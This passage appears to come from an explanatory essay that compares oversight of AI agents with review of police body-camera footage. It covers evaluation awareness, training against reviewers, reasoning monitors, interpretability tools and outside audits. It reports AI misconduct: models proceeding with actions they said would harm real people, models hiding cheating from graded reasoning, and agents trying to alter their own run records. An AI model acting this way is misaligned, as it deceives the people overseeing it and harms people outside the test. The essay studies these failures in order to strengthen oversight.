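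Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went further by recreating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

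Good behaviour in an evaluation is much weaker evidence about a model than bad behaviour is. Newer models have behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models are aware of being evaluated. Police chiefs face a similar difficulty when officers behave well on the day of an inspection.

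### Training against the reviewer

When a department scores its officers, they learn over months what raises their scores, though some don't care. Scores affect behavior far more directly when they are used to train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to earn better scores, so the model will tend to exploit any consistent mistake the reviewer makes, even without any intention to deceive.

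Ignoring false alarms, the rate of flags is a product:

flag rate = (share of runs with misconduct) × (share of that misconduct the reviewer catches)

If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the flag rate is 8%. Suppose training reduces the flag rate to 2%. Misconduct may have fallen to 2.5% of runs, with the reviewer still catching 80% of it, or it may still occur in 10% of runs, with the reviewer now catching only 20%. Because the flag rate is the same either way, a developer needs a check that played no part in training, just as the trials of Truleo needed independent human raters.

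The same danger applies to written reasoning. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. Developers have therefore had reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, but this is hard in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that training had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the amount of exposure as "quite a lot". Innocent-looking reasoning from those models is therefore weaker evidence that they are not cheating.

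OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. This resembles the chilling effect at the Federal Reserve, where newer members asked fewer questions once they expected publication. Chilling is a concern in human institutions partly because people lose some freedom to speak, whereas the problem with agents is that the reviewer has less material to examine. Shorter reasoning is not necessarily less informative, since a model may cut repetition first. A researcher would have to test whether monitors catch fewer problems when they read the shorter version.

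A model's written reasoning may leave out most of its work even if nobody has penalised that reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models in the test. A model that can do this much mathematics without writing steps could presumably also do some planning without writing it down.

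Developers report the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

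AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. When told to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models do so better than earlier ones, but they have trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. However, AISI sees no sign that monitoring will become easier again by itself. Police reviewers never had a comparable source of evidence to lose, since body cameras record what officers say and do but not what they think.

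### Turning internal activity into text

A model's internal activity offers another kind of evidence. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what it is doing but mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate them. One copy turns an activation into a written description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers:

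activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. This is like judging a witness's description of a face by how well an artist can draw the face from it. If the drawing is accurate, the description must have contained the important details.

Nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful, so a description might include a phrase that helps the second copy but misleads a human. The researchers did find that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by independent methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, which a reviewer who read only the transcript would have missed.

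By December 2026 Anthropic was using tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its working systems. Lindsey says the interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has been difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

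If descriptions of a model's activations become reliable, they could help explain why an agent acted as it did, a question that police archives like Oakland's can't answer about people. Such descriptions are at least an attempt to read motive. But finding a thought doesn't show that it caused the action. An agent could register that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. When Anthropic scores its audits, it tries to deal with this by asking whether the awareness is connected to a choice, but a judge model provides the answer, and that model's accuracy then needs checking.

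### Missing transcripts

The largest uncertainty in the New York audits is how many stops police officers make off camera, which the auditors can't estimate. Officers can leave a camera off or mute it. Reviews of AI agents can in principle avoid this problem, because agents act through software and the developer can log every command automatically.

The record still has gaps, and developers cause many of them. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts because the company hadn't identified them as relevant. The headings in thezvi's commentary on the August risk report mention an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter their own run records, although METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their reasoning, according to 凤凰网. Outside companies that use a model may keep logs only briefly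 or not at all.

A developer could use its records of computing time to check whether every hour of agent work has a matching transcript, just as a city can check its videos against dispatch logs. That would reveal missing transcripts, but not effects that the transcripts leave out. A transcript contains the message an agent sent, and perhaps the reply, but not what happened to the recipient afterward. In the AISI incident, some of the harm fell on people outside the test.

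### What outside reviewers can see

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low. It had called the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Part of its argument was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. This matters because finding no serious misconduct is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected it.

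METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

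The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Particular cases can show how a monitoring system actually performs, while a description of how it works mostly covers what it should catch. Outsiders who had only the public version could not have known to lower their estimate of the monitoring's strength. People who saw the New York police department's compilation of the Richards shooting and assumed it was complete were in the same position.

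Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and didn't examine the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which affected the conclusions. But an institution that can veto a review has influence even if it never does so, because the reviewer knows it can.

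Access has since improved. According to a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team. The report's headline says Anthropic cannot veto publication of the resulting risk analysis. Earlier in the year, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in a pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

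Giving reviewers more access has not always given the public more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, and police departments also have good reasons for withholding some footage, but outsiders cannot check whether these reasons cover everything withheld.

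METR's work at Anthropic differs from police oversight in two ways. METR works there by agreement, whereas a court ordered the oversight of the New York police. METR also has the right to disclose that the company redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Police departments that release edited video could accept the same condition, with little loss of privacy, by letting an outside reviewer watch the full recording and state publicly whether the cuts matter.
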